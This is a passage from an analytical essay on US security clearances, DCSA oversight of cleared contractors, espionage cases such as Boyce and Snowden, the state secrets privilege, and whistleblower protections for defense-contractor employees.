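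The government appealed in January 2026. In May, in a case about executive orders against law firms, one of its lawyers told the same appeals court that judges cannot review a president's decision to revoke a clearance, whatever the reason. According to Foretek (2026), in *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*, those reasons included a person's race or refusal to pay a million-dollar bribe. If the courts accept this argument, clearance holders will have no protection in court against a president who revokes their clearances to punish them.

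Other revocations came with little explanation. In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence announced on X that she had revoked 37 clearances. One belonged to Harry Hannah, who had worked in intelligence for 41 years. The Steady State and Hannah (2026) say in *Purged by Tweet* that he received no warning, interview or specific allegation, and that the purpose was to frighten people still serving into silence. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force Secretary, said in August 2026 that he would sue to get his clearance back (Associated Press, *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration to restore his security clearance*, 2026).

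These are mostly former officials and lawyers, so their cases are weak evidence of the risk to an ordinary engineer. But a presidential memorandum of April 2025 was also aimed at employees of a private company. It revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity official who had rejected Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election, and told agencies to suspend the clearances of people at SentinelOne, where he worked, pending a review. Their only connection to the dispute was working at the same company as Krebs. Eisenhower's order covers final denials and revocations, so it may give employees little help against a suspension. Whistleblower law protects some employees who report wrongdoing, but not those targeted only for working with someone the president dislikes.

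### Ayres's list and the reply from consent

Ayres expected that protecting plutonium would lead to background checks, covert surveillance, wiretaps and informers. The table shows how much the clearance system uses them.

| Measure | Use on people with clearances | Reach beyond them |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks | Required for everyone with access, and continued through automated checks | Investigators question acquaintances and collect details about relatives and partners |
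| Covert surveillance | Companies monitor classified computers and look for insider threats, but employees know about these programs | Uncleared people are not enrolled |
| Wiretaps | A clearance gives officials no general power to tap a phone | Other laws allow taps on anyone, usually with a court order |
| Informers | Employees must report on cleared colleagues, and hearings can use secret informants | The duty to report covers only cleared colleagues, though police and intelligence agencies use informers under other rules |

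Background checks affect people who never applied. When hackers stole the government's investigation files, in a breach discovered in 2015, officials counted 19.7 million applicants among the victims. Another 1.8 million victims were not applicants, but mostly applicants' spouses or partners. These people had lost some privacy even before the theft, but the government had not put them under continuing surveillance.

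The usual reply to Ayres is that cleared employees have consented and can leave. The Tidewell engineer can stop the process at any time, although the company must tell DCSA that she has withdrawn and why. Her consent is a good answer to Jungk, who feared a state that would watch everyone, but it does not help her relatives, whose names she has to provide. It also continues after she leaves, since under Clinton's order employees allow investigators to obtain their financial and foreign travel records for three years after their access ends, if there are grounds for suspicion.

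The judges in Dorfmont's case thought she had lost only the chance to do cleared work. Greene lost much more, because the aircraft industry in the 1950s depended so heavily on military contracts that an aeronautical engineer could hardly find a job in it without a clearance.

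## How well cleared contractors protect secrets

The government screens employees and inspects companies to protect secrets, but it has little direct evidence of how often secrets leak. GAO's April 2026 audit of DCSA is the fullest recent account. The auditors analyzed DCSA's data and interviewed officials and industry representatives, but did not test any company's security themselves. In April and May 2025, they also held 12 focus groups with 80 of the agency's regional staff, about a quarter of that workforce. Four groups consisted of inspectors, four of computer security and counterintelligence specialists, and four of managers. The auditors chose the inspectors and specialists at random, which is better than relying on volunteers, but all the participants had an interest in the result. Participants in every group said that more staff would reduce risk.

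### Violations and vulnerabilities in fiscal 2025

DCSA spent $163.2 million on industrial security in fiscal 2025. The 479 people doing the work, 329 of them in the field, completed 4,634 security reviews.

The agency's records for the year include 815 security violations, which are failures to follow the rules that could reasonably lead to the loss or compromise of classified information. According to GAO, 58.9 percent of these, about 480, were data spills, in which classified information ends up on an unclassified system. A Tidewell engineer would cause a spill by typing a secret pump measurement into an ordinary email. Improper storage accounted for another 11.5 percent. Unauthorized disclosure and physical loss, which sound more like the public's idea of a leak, made up 6.5 and 6.3 percent, or about 50 cases each.

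DCSA also listed 1,032 open vulnerabilities in September 2025, meaning weaknesses that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. About 70 percent involved faulty procedures, missing training, poor control over who had access, or failures to report. Only 11 percent concerned the security of computer systems. Much of this is paperwork, but some of it matters, since the access category includes giving people information they have no need to know.

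### How often the inspectors come

Under Defense Department guidance, facilities that hold classified material or have foreign owners under a protective agreement are due for a review every 12 months, and the rest every 18 months. By that standard, 9,611 of the 12,519 facilities were due for a review in fiscal 2023. DCSA completed 3,618 reviews that year, or 38 percent of the number due. DCSA has improved since then, though how much depends on the comparison.

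| Comparison for fiscal 2025 | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All cleared facilities | 4,634 ÷ 12,500 | 37 percent at most, or one review every 32 months |
| Reviews due | 4,634 ÷ 9,611 | 48 percent, if as many were due as in 2023 |
| Facilities outside the national center | 4,534 ÷ 7,500 | 60 percent at most, or one review every 20 months |

Two of the results are upper limits because DCSA may have reviewed some facilities more than once. The last row leaves out about 5,000 facilities that keep no classified material or classified computers on site. DCSA assigns these to a national center, which carried out about 100 reviews in fiscal 2025, all of them remote. The guidance does not exempt such facilities, but DCSA can defer a review if it thinks the risk is low. Leaving them out gives a fairer picture of how often inspectors visit the places where companies keep secrets. But it also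 assumes that the center's facilities can safely go mostly unreviewed, which the regional staff doubted. All 12 focus groups criticized the center, and one participant said that every facility they had taken over from it was "a mess."

In June 2023 DCSA told its superiors that it had the resources to carry out required oversight of only 25 to 30 percent of the cleared industrial base. That figure is lower than the share of reviews it completed that year. The memo was a request for money, so the agency had reason to describe its position as bleakly as it could. But the shortage is real and goes back years. Some time before GAO's 2018 audit, DCSA's predecessor told Congress that it had been unable to review about 60 percent of cleared facilities, according to HSToday's *DOD's Defense Security Service Should Address Challenges as New Approach Is Piloted*.

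Officials also told GAO that for every year a review is late, they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities. If the same factor applies in the second year, a company two years overdue would have 2.25 to 6.25 times as many as one reviewed on time. This is a rough estimate. GAO did not publish the calculation behind the officials' figure, and the overdue companies are not a typical group because DCSA decides which reviews to put off.

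### Why nobody knows the leak rate

To calculate a leak rate, the government would need to know how many secrets companies hold and how many of those secrets reached someone who should not have them. The count of 815 violations measures neither, so dividing it by the 12,500 facilities does not show that about one company in fifteen leaks each year.

Contractors report most of the violations themselves. A company that monitors its computers closely will find and report more spills than one that never looks, so a high count can be a sign of good security. Many spills probably do little harm, because the company finds the file and deletes it before any outsider sees it. But some companies hardly look for trouble. When an inspector asked a five-person company about its program for detecting insider threats, it answered, "we look at each other and that's it." In half of the focus groups, staff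 complained that companies do their annual self-inspections carelessly or that their insider-threat programs are ineffective.

An employer's security records may also look normal while an employee is spying. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947*, studied 209 Americans who had committed espionage or related offenses, and 56 of them had continued for five years or more. The share who continued that long fell from 37 percent among those who started before 1980 to 18 percent among those who started in 1990 or later. Some of this decline may not be real, because the study could not count recent spies who had not yet been caught.

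GAO had already identified this gap in the evidence in an earlier audit. It concluded that DCSA's predecessor, which monitored more than 11,000 contractor facilities, could not assure other agencies that its oversight reduced the risk of compromise, because its performance measures were not directly connected to the protection of information. Counts of inspections and violations still show how much attention companies get, but individual cases are better evidence of what goes wrong when a secret is lost.

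### Boyce at TRW

Christopher Boyce was 21 when TRW, a California company that built satellites for the CIA, hired him as a clerk in 1974. Within months he had a Top Secret clearance and a job in the "black vault," a room where a few employees exchanged coded messages with the CIA. From 1975 until late 1976 he photographed documents and code cards, and a childhood friend, Andrew Daulton Lee, sold them to Soviet intelligence officers in Mexico City.

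Prosecutors alleged that the two men had sold thousands of classified documents. At the trials, prosecutors referred to only one, a study of an abandoned satellite project, according to *Soviet Spies Got Data on Satellites Intended for Monitoring Arms Pact*. The public therefore has no full account of the damage. In *Boyce's Espionage Delayed SALT, Compromised U.S., Moynihan Says*, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan said the Soviets could now block the satellites, and that fear of this did as much as anything to sink an arms control treaty. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan was surely also a major reason the treaty failed.

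Boyce described the security failures to a Senate subcommittee in April 1985. Investigators had spoken to his parents and their acquaintances but not to him or his friends, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SPY* (1985). He got the job because his father, a former FBI agent, knew a senior security official at TRW. His supervisor came and went with a badge that had a monkey's face on it, and the staff mixed cocktails in the machine for destroying codes. Guards never searched the satchel Boyce used to carry documents out. He once hid some documents in a potted plant and asked a guard to carry the plant back in.

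Boyce remembered only two government inspections of the vault. During one, the inspector looked closely at a packet of code cards that Boyce had opened and clumsily resealed, seemed puzzled, and then complained about a missing item instead. More frequent inspections like that one might not have caught him. Boyce had an obvious motive to blame the system, but TRW's witnesses confirmed that the company had since tightened its security, so his account was probably at least partly true.

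### Snowden at Booz Allen Hamilton

Edward Snowden worked for the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton when he gave journalists secret files from the National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013. He had taken an estimated 1.5 million classified documents, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016). Journalists published only a small part of them, including evidence that telephone companies were giving the NSA their customers' calling records. The committee called Snowden's leak the "largest and most damaging" public release of classified information in American intelligence history.

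Snowden and others rejected the committee's report, which attributed his actions more to petty workplace disputes than to conscience (The Intercept, *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods*, 2016). This disagreement is about his motives and has little bearing on how he got the documents out.

The need-to-know rule and computer monitoring both failed in Snowden's case. His technical work gave him wide access to the NSA's network, and its controls did not stop him from collecting files unrelated to his job or alert anyone in time. He used the network at an NSA site in Hawaii, so an inspector could have spent a month in the offices of his employer, Booz Allen, without finding any sign of the theft. An inspector could miss a theft in the same way at the many cleared facilities whose employees see secrets only on someone else's premises. Those employers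 must report suspicious behavior, but the host can more easily notice what the employees copy.

### The F-35 design data

In 2009 the American press reported that intruders had broken into the computers of companies working on the F-35 fighter and copied several terabytes of data about its design and electronics. The companies reportedly kept the most sensitive data on computers not connected to the internet, which the intruders did not reach.

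In this case, the weak point was ordinary company networks. Separating classified systems from the internet seems to have worked, but much of the value of an aircraft's design lies in unclassified details. Enough of these details can save a foreign engineer years of testing. The Defense Department has since imposed separate cybersecurity rules on companies that hold sensitive unclassified data.

The theft complicates the case for bounded secrecy. Limiting what officials may classify protects the public from excessive secrecy, but it also leaves valuable material with weaker protection. Each theft of that material gives officials a reason to extend controls beyond classified work, as they now propose to do with foreign ownership reviews.

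### Losses inside the government

All three cases have close counterparts at government agencies. John Walker, a Navy radioman, passed American codes to the Soviet Union for about twenty years, compared with 21 months for Boyce. Ana Montes spied for Cuba for 17 years and became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top specialist on the country. Chelsea Manning, an Army analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of files from a military network and gave them to WikiLeaks three years before Snowden's disclosures. Hackers stole the background investigation files from the government's personnel agency.

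Herbig's data allow a broader comparison.

| Job while spying | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformed military | 34 | 35 | 16 |
| Civil servant | 15 | 16 | 15 |
| Government contractor | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| Job unrelated to the espionage | 11 | 15 | 20 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Over the whole period, 131 of the offenders worked directly for the government and 30 worked for contractors. Herbig worked for Northrop Grumman, a large contractor, but the cases come from public sources that anyone can check. The study doesn't give the number of cleared people in each group, so the totals don't show that contractors are more trustworthy. The contractors' share rose from 12 to 21 percent, but that doesn't show that they have become less trustworthy. Herbig thought the rise probably reflected the hiring of many more contractors after the attacks of September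 11, 2001.

The categories also overlap. Benjamin Bishop, a retired Army officer, was working as a contractor at a military headquarters in Hawaii when he gave secrets to a Chinese graduate student with whom he was having an affair. He hid the relationship by changing her name to a man's on his disclosure forms. Bishop counts as a contractor in the table, but he worked at a government site, and the reporting rule he evaded relied on his honesty, so a civil servant could have evaded it the same way.

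Private ownership adds a problem of its own. In the 1980s a Pentagon committee found that contractors had a strong incentive to get clearances for as many employees as possible, because they could lose future contracts if they had too few cleared staff. That incentive leads them to get more people cleared to see secrets than the work requires. But the Pentagon admitted that its own offices also requested too many clearances, out of excessive caution. According to U.S. News & World Report's *Pentagon's Porous Security Shield* (1985), four million Americans then held clearances, and another 280,000 applications were pending. The system that vetted both contractor and government employees could not examine so many people carefully.

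The evidence therefore gives little reason to think that secrets would be safer if the government took over the companies, since Walker and Montes got past the same kinds of safeguards from inside the government. Ownership may still affect who pays for security and who gets the blame when it fails.

### Whether stricter protection would cost more liberty

Light inspection is probably one reason the regime seems so compatible with ordinary business. At the 2025 rate, Tidewell would see an inspector every two or three years. The government leaves most companies alone for long periods, but it keeps checking their employees' records. In fiscal 2023, DCSA spent $102.8 million on industrial security and at least $1.2 billion on vetting people, including soldiers and civil servants.

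DCSA could roughly double its inspections and meet its own schedule with little effect on liberty. The inspections take up managers' time, but they mostly concern safes, records and computers that a company has agreed to open to the government. Some of the measures Boyce recommended to the senators would also have little effect on liberty, such as metal detectors at the doors and alarm tags on documents, like those in library books. Stricter limits on what one person can copy from a network would have made Snowden's task much harder without requiring anyone to ask about his opinions.

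Stricter screening of people has greater drawbacks. Boyce believed he would never have got the job if investigators had asked his friends about his drug use and his contempt for the CIA. He also thought most young Americans of his generation would have looked just as unreliable. A test strict enough to exclude him would have excluded many others, partly because of their politics, who would never have sold a secret. He told the senators he would not have considered spying if he had expected a polygraph test when he left the company. That may be true, but such a test also threatens honest employees who fail it.

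Politicians often favor this kind of remedy after a major loss. In its first major bill after Snowden's disclosures, the House Intelligence Committee responded mainly by making personnel security more rigorous, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The committee did not ask whether its own oversight had been too closed to public concerns. This fits Ayres's expectation that a theft would lead to closer scrutiny of people, though here the scrutiny fell on clearance holders, not the public.

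The pressure for more control is also weaker than the nuclear-state thesis would suggest. In 2023 DCSA's preferred plan called for 436 more inspectors, specialists and managers. By September 2025 the Pentagon had adopted none of the agency's proposals, even though DCSA had warned that adversaries could operate undetected at cleared sites. Pentagon officials said the request lacked supporting data and were considering longer intervals between reviews instead, while DCSA was testing a plan to hand more of the review work to contractor personnel. Governments can tolerate some espionage because the damage is usually gradual and they can change a code or redesign a weapon. They would find it much harder to tolerate the theft of plutonium, or of the model weights of a dangerous AI system, which a thief could use at once.

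## Courts, Congress and the public when a contractor's work is secret

Unlike cleared employees, voters and people injured by a secret program have not agreed to background checks or a duty of silence. They rely on judges, legislators and journalists to find out what companies do for the government and to stop it when it is wrong. If secrecy left those outsiders powerless, that would support Winner's external claim, even if every contractor kept its security controls on its own premises.

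### How the state secrets privilege works

In October 1948, a B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment on a test flight crashed at Waycross, Georgia, after an engine caught fire. The crash killed six crew members and three civilian contractors. The contractors' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused to show it even to the trial judge, so the judge treated the government as negligent and ruled for the widows. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), which gave the state secrets privilege its modern form.

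The state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of a civil case. It belongs to the government alone, so a contractor can neither claim it to avoid a lawsuit nor waive it to clear its name. The head of the department concerned must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege. A judge then decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose military matters that should stay secret. The more the other side needs the evidence, the more closely the judge should examine the claim. But once the judge is satisfied that secrets are at stake, the privilege applies however much the other side needs the evidence.

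The justices upheld the Air Force's claim without reading the report. They reasoned that the report would probably mention the secret equipment, and that the widows could instead have accepted the Air Force's offer to let them question the surviving crew. The widows later settled for $170,000, about three-quarters of what the trial judge had awarded.

Half a century later, a daughter of one of the dead men found the declassified report online. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the families told the Supreme Court that the Air Force's sworn statements were false and that errors by the base commander, the mechanics and the crew caused the crash. The justices declined to reopen the case. The government denied any fraud, and a federal judge dismissed a new suit. *The State Secrets Privilege* (Elsea and Liu, 2022) recounts that the judge thought the report might reasonably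 have revealed something about the Air Force's engineering work, if not about the secret equipment. That is a weaker reason for secrecy than the one the Supreme Court had accepted. Even if the Air Force was honest, a judge who had read the report at the time might have been able to release the parts about the engine.

A successful state secrets claim usually removes some evidence and lets the case continue, but it can end the case. Elsea and Liu describe a suit against Raytheon by the widow of Nathan White, a Navy pilot who died when one of the company's Patriot missiles hit his plane. In 2008 a judge accepted that she might be able to make an initial case from unprivileged evidence, but dismissed the suit because Raytheon could not defend itself fairly without revealing how the missile worked.

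### The A-12 and a dispute without an answer

Secrecy can also prevent a contractor from having its case heard in court. In 1988 the Navy gave McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics a $4.8 billion fixed-price contract to develop the A-12 Avenger, a stealth aircraft for carriers. By December 1990 the companies were almost two years late and spending at least $120 million a month. They offered to absorb a loss of $1.5 billion if the Navy would pay their further costs. The Navy canceled the contract in January 1991 and demanded that they return about $1.35 billion.

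The companies sued, arguing that the government had caused the delay by withholding its knowledge of the stealth technology in two secret Air Force planes, the B-2 and the F-117A. To let them make this argument, the government gave ten members of their legal team access to secret information about those planes. In March 1993 a former Navy official, answering questions under oath, revealed secrets that neither side's lawyers had permission to know. Copies of the testimony circulated for a month before security officials noticed. After a second leak in July, the trial court stopped all inquiry into what the government had known.

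Years of appeals followed. *High Court Hears Oral Argument in State Secrets Privilege Case* (Donohue, 2011) reports that at the last hearing, Justice Elena Kagan described the government's position as heads or tails, the government wins. The U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011) was more even-handed, holding unanimously that if secrecy prevents a court from hearing a plausible defense, the court cannot enforce the claim. The Navy could not recover its $1.35 billion on the disputed ground, and the companies could not revive a $1.2 billion award that they had earlier won and then lost. The two sides settled in 2014, when the companies agreed to provide aircraft and shipbuilding credits worth about $400 million.

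The justices wrote that both parties "must have assumed the risk" that secrets would prevent a trial. That is reasonable for large companies that chose secret work and could price in the risk. The case is therefore weak evidence that contractor secrecy harms outsiders, although taxpayers never got a ruling on who was to blame for a failure that cost them $2.68 billion.

### Alleged torture victims and a Boeing subsidiary

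Five men, all foreign citizens, sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary that sold flight planning. They alleged that the CIA had them flown to prisons in countries such as Egypt, Morocco and Afghanistan, where interrogators tortured them, and that Jeppesen had planned the flights knowing what they were for. One man said that his captors in Morocco had cut him all over with a scalpel. The case ended before any court could decide whether the allegations were true.

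Before Jeppesen answered the complaint, the government intervened and claimed the state secrets privilege. Three judges of the Ninth Circuit let the case go ahead, but a larger panel dismissed it in September 2010, by six votes to five. The majority in *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan, Inc.* agreed that the existence of the CIA's program was no longer secret, since the president had acknowledged it, and assumed that the plaintiffs might prove their case from public documents. But the majority thought Jeppesen could say almost nothing in its defense without revealing how the government does or does not run covert operations.

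The dissenters objected that nobody yet knew what Jeppesen's defense would be. They wanted the government to claim the privilege over particular evidence as it came up. This would have given the men a chance to use what was already public, and a judge could still have ended the case later. But the A-12 testimony shows that a witness can reveal a secret before anyone can intervene.

The majority conceded that dismissal removed "one important check on alleged abuse by government officials and putative contractors." They suggested that the government could compensate the men voluntarily, or that Congress could investigate, pay them through a private bill or create a new right to sue. Each of these remedies depends on the executive branch, which was accused of the abuse, or on Congress, whose members foreign prisoners cannot vote for.

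Contractors do not always escape in this way. In 2014 a Senate committee published a long summary of its investigation into CIA interrogations. This disclosure made it possible for two former prisoners and the family of a third, who had died in custody, to sue the two psychologists who had designed the methods as CIA contractors. The government let the case proceed with limits on the evidence, and the psychologists settled in 2017.

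But a later attempt to question the same men failed. Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantanamo Bay, wanted their testimony for a criminal investigation in Poland, where the CIA had allegedly held him. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled against him because the government had never confirmed the location, although it was widely known. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in dissent that the ruling might spare the government some embarrassment but would not "safeguard any secret."

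### Telephone companies and warrantless surveillance

The strongest evidence that private firms' secret work has affected ordinary citizens is the role of telephone companies in government surveillance. In December 2005 the *New York Times* reported that the NSA was intercepting calls and emails without warrants, with the companies' help. President George W. Bush confirmed that he had authorized a program after the September 11, 2001, attacks, but said it covered only communications with one end outside the country.

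Customers filed dozens of lawsuits alleging that the companies had given the government direct access to nearly everything that passed through their American facilities. They alleged that AT&T was diverting internet traffic into secure rooms in San Francisco. Some of the evidence came from Mark Klein, a former AT&T technician, who described equipment he had seen at the company, according to Egelko (2011). The government claimed the state secrets privilege, but in 2006 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the leading case, finding that its subject was "hardly a secret" after so much public discussion.

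Congress ended most of these suits with the FISA Amendments Act of 2008. Under the act, a court must dismiss a suit against a company for helping an intelligence agency if the Attorney General certifies that one of five conditions applies:

- a special surveillance court had ordered the help
- the government had provided a written certification of a kind that other laws allow
- the government had issued a directive under the surveillance statutes
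- the help was part of an antiterrorism program that the president authorized between September 2001 and January 2007, and officials had told the company in writing that the program was lawful
- the company had not helped at all

The judge checks only that substantial evidence supports the Attorney General's certification. If the Attorney General says that disclosure would harm national security, the judge reads the evidence in private and may not reveal which condition for dismissal applies. A customer can therefore lose without learning whether the company did what the suit alleged. In *Hepting v. AT&T Corp* (2011), the Ninth Circuit upheld the law and the dismissal of 33 suits. The Attorney General had denied that the alleged "dragnet" existed and had given his reasons in secret.

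A Senate committee had argued that companies might refuse lawful requests if they had to fight years of litigation over past ones. The argument has some force, because a company that relies on a written assurance from the Attorney General is less to blame than the officials who gave it. But the fear of lawsuits also gives a company a reason to ask for a court order. Qwest, a telephone company in Denver, reportedly refused to hand over calling records because it doubted that the request was legal. The act's protection for companies that joined programs resting only on the president's authority does not extend past January 2007. Still, a company that cooperates with a legally doubtful program today has seen Congress protect others from lawsuits after the fact.

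Congress left customers free to sue the government, but those suits failed too. AT&T customers brought one in September 2008. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Jewel v. National Security Agency*, a judge ruled in 2019 that they had no admissible evidence that the NSA had intercepted their own messages. He had read classified evidence on this question but could not disclose what it contained. An appeals court agreed in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2022. The case lasted almost 14 years and ended without a final ruling on whether the surveillance was legal.

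A Muslim charity came closer because the Treasury had accidentally given it a top secret document that allegedly proved the NSA had listened to its communications. The courts would not let the charity use the document. A trial judge later let the case proceed despite the state secrets privilege, but an appeals court dismissed it in 2012 because the government had not consented to such a suit.

Politics did more than the courts to limit the surveillance. Two years after Snowden's disclosures, Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of calling records, which he had revealed. Phone companies now kept the records, and the NSA needed a court order to search them for particular numbers or people. In 2017 the surveillance court approved tighter rules for collecting internet traffic in transit, which required the NSA to destroy much of its older data. In 2024, however, Congress broadened the range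 of businesses that the government can compel to help with surveillance.

Even if the Attorney General was right to deny that there was a dragnet, the calling records were those of people who had never worked with secrets. This contradicts the claim that control has always stayed inside the firms that do secret work. It supports the nuclear-state thesis less well as an explanation, because the government sought the companies' help to find terrorists, not to guard a dangerous technology, and chose them because they carried the public's messages. Jungk had predicted that terrorism and "atomic anxiety" together would lead to mass surveillance, but terrorism led to it without the atomic anxiety.

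### Which members of Congress may know

An engineer with a Top Secret clearance can learn about a special access program only if its managers admit her. The same principle applies to the people who oversee the program.

The defense secretary must report on these programs every year to the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers and to their defense subcommittees. No program may start until 30 days after the committees receive notice. An Air Force instruction quoted by the Federation of American Scientists gives members of these committees access to all the programs except a few "of extreme sensitivity." For those, the U.S. Code lets the secretary leave information out of the report and give it only to the chairman and senior minority member of each committee and subcommittee, about a dozen of Congress's 535 members.

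The few legislators briefed on secret programs can withhold money from any they dislike. But they cannot explain their objections to colleagues or voters, and they have little expert help. Other legislators must vote on budgets that include programs they know nothing about.

Aftergood (2011), in *Air Force SAP Policy Limits Congressional Contacts*, reported that the Air Force had "strictly forbidden" its employees and cleared companies to brief members of Congress or their staff on special access programs without approval. The rule makes it harder for a company to lobby for its secret program without the Pentagon's knowledge, or to warn Congress that the program is failing.

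Congress has pushed back with a newer law, summarized in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §119a*. It bars the defense secretary and the Director of National Intelligence from reducing the access to classified programs that congressional committees had when the 2022 defense authorization act became law. It also requires that the committees get access to new programs within their jurisdiction.

Auditors' access is less secure. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Directive Allows for GAO Access to Intel Programs* reports that, under a Pentagon directive, GAO staff can enter a special access program only if the Pentagon office in charge of such programs agrees after consulting congressional leaders. GAO's *Special Operations Forces* (2026) found that the Pentagon's own civilian-led office that oversees special operations purchases could not always get program information or attend the relevant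 meetings.

An auditor also depends on agencies to answer questions. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* describes agencies that ignored GAO's emails or did not acknowledge its audits. When a consumer finance agency refused to cooperate during much of 2025, GAO had to rely on court filings and press releases to study it. That agency's work is mostly public. Auditors of a secret weapons program would have far fewer public documents to use.

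### What an employee can report

Suppose the Tidewell engineer discovers that her company has falsified tests of its pump software. The main whistleblower law for defense contractors bars Tidewell from firing or demoting her for reporting this to a member of Congress, an inspector general, GAO, the Justice Department, an official who oversees the contract, or a manager at Tidewell responsible for investigating misconduct. If Tidewell retaliates, she can complain to the Defense Department's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The department can then order Tidewell to reinstate her with back pay. If she has received no relief after 210 days, she can sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury.

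The law does not permit her to reveal classified information to people not authorized to see it. She can tell a senator's uncleared assistant that the tests were false, but not what the secret pump data show. If the project were a special access program, she might have trouble finding anyone in Congress allowed to hear the details. Her best option is probably the inspector general, whose cleared staff can examine the evidence. But an inspector general depends on the executive branch for protection. In January 2025 President Trump fired the Defense Department's inspector general, along with more than a dozen others, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires.

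Employees of intelligence contractors have weaker whistleblower rights. Congress excluded them when it expanded the defense whistleblower law in 2013, so the law would not have protected Snowden if Booz Allen had fired him for taking his complaints about the NSA to an official channel. In January 2018 Congress banned reprisals against these employees, but left enforcement to the executive branch instead of the courts. Another law forbids officials to revoke a clearance as punishment for a lawful report. Employees can appeal a revocation only within the executive branch, and since *Egan* judges have been reluctant to review the merits of clearance decisions.

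Secrecy can defeat even a claim that has nothing to do with intelligence policy. Jeffrey Sterling, a CIA officer, sued the agency for racial discrimination, and the courts dismissed his suit after the CIA claimed the state secrets privilege. A contractor's employee whose evidence of retaliation was mostly classified could face the same obstacle.

No whistleblower law protects a cleared employee who gives classified information to a journalist. Yet the press did much to reveal the programs behind the Jeppesen and AT&T cases. A former Jeppesen employee was the source for the first article about the company's work for the CIA, according to Common Dreams (2010). In the AT&T case, Klein was an ordinary technician who had no clearance, had signed no secrecy agreement with the government, and had noticed a room he was not allowed to enter. Journalists are therefore much more likely to hear about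 and expose a secret program that depends on a company's ordinary business than one that a small group of cleared engineers runs behind locked doors.

### Fraud suits and debarment

The False Claims Act gives employees a financial reason to report fraud. A private person can sue a contractor on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15 to 30 percent of whatever the government recovers. The company may have to pay three times the government's loss. Booz Allen faced such a suit over its accounts even though it does secret work. In 2023 it paid $377 million to settle claims that it had charged the government for costs of its commercial and foreign business, and the former employee who brought the suit received nearly $70 million.

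The False Claims Act is less useful when the fraud concerns the secret technology itself. An accountant can prove overbilling from time sheets, but proving that a secret weapon fails usually requires explaining how it is supposed to work. Nira Schwartz, an engineer at TRW, accused the company in the 1990s of falsifying tests of a missile defense system. The government claimed the state secrets privilege, and the court dismissed her suit.

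The government can also debar a contractor, usually for up to three years, or suspend it during an investigation. Either step bars the company from new contracts across the government, whether or not the work is secret. In 2003 the Air Force suspended three of Boeing's rocket businesses after Boeing employees obtained documents belonging to a rival, Lockheed Martin. It also took away launches worth about $1 billion. The suspension lasted 20 months, but Boeing kept its other military business, which the Pentagon probably could not have done without.

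### Whether secrecy gives large contractors political power

The government's dependence on a few contractors is central to the argument that secret work has given them political influence. Clearance rules make it hard for newcomers to compete, and companies already inside a secret program know things their rivals do not. As rivals drop out, the government comes to depend on the few that remain. Those companies can then charge more and spend part of the profit on lobbying for further contracts, while outsiders know too little to judge whether the contracts are worth the money.

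There is evidence for parts of this. The Pentagon reported in 2022 that the number of its main aerospace and defense contractors had fallen from 51 to five since the 1990s. Congress's auditors found that 14 large contractors employed about 1,700 of the department's former senior and acquisition officials in 2019. The A-12's developers complained that they could not get what the government had learned from earlier stealth planes, a problem that Lockheed and Northrop, which had built those planes, did not have. Secrecy also seems to have delayed the discovery of the A-12's problems. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress in April 1990 that the program was going well, but within weeks the contractors reported serious delays and rising costs.

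Secrecy is not the main reason there are so few defense contractors. Military budgets shrank after the Cold War, and in 1993 Pentagon officials told industry executives that many of their firms would have to merge or close. Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas four years later. Airlines and meatpackers have also consolidated, though their work doesn't require security clearances. Defense contractors don't lobby unusually heavily either. In 2023 they reported spending roughly $140 million on federal lobbying, while makers of drugs and other health products reported more than $350 million.

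The F-35 is a useful comparison with the A-12 because its costs are largely public and GAO audits it almost every year, yet it has run years late and far over budget. A company with suppliers in many congressional districts can protect an expensive program without hiding it, and publicity can help, since members of Congress like to take credit for local jobs. Secrecy matters more when a program has no public constituency. If only a dozen legislators know it exists, a contractor with permission to talk to them has few people to persuade, and a competitor with a better idea may not know there is anything to compete for.

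## Private nuclear firms and whether the record contradicts the thesis

The closest test of the nuclear-state thesis is the record of the private organizations that make nuclear fuel or run weapons laboratories.

### From state monopoly to licensed companies

The United States at first allowed no private ownership of bomb material. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the AEC and gave it ownership of plutonium and uranium-235, the form of uranium that fuels most reactors and some bombs, according to Selyukh's *Timeline of U.S. nuclear reprocessing* (2010).

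Private organizations still did much of the weapons work. The University of California had run the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos since 1943, and in 1949 a subsidiary of AT&T took over Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of warheads. The government owned the buildings and the plutonium, and the contractors employed the scientists. Contractors run the laboratories on the same terms today.

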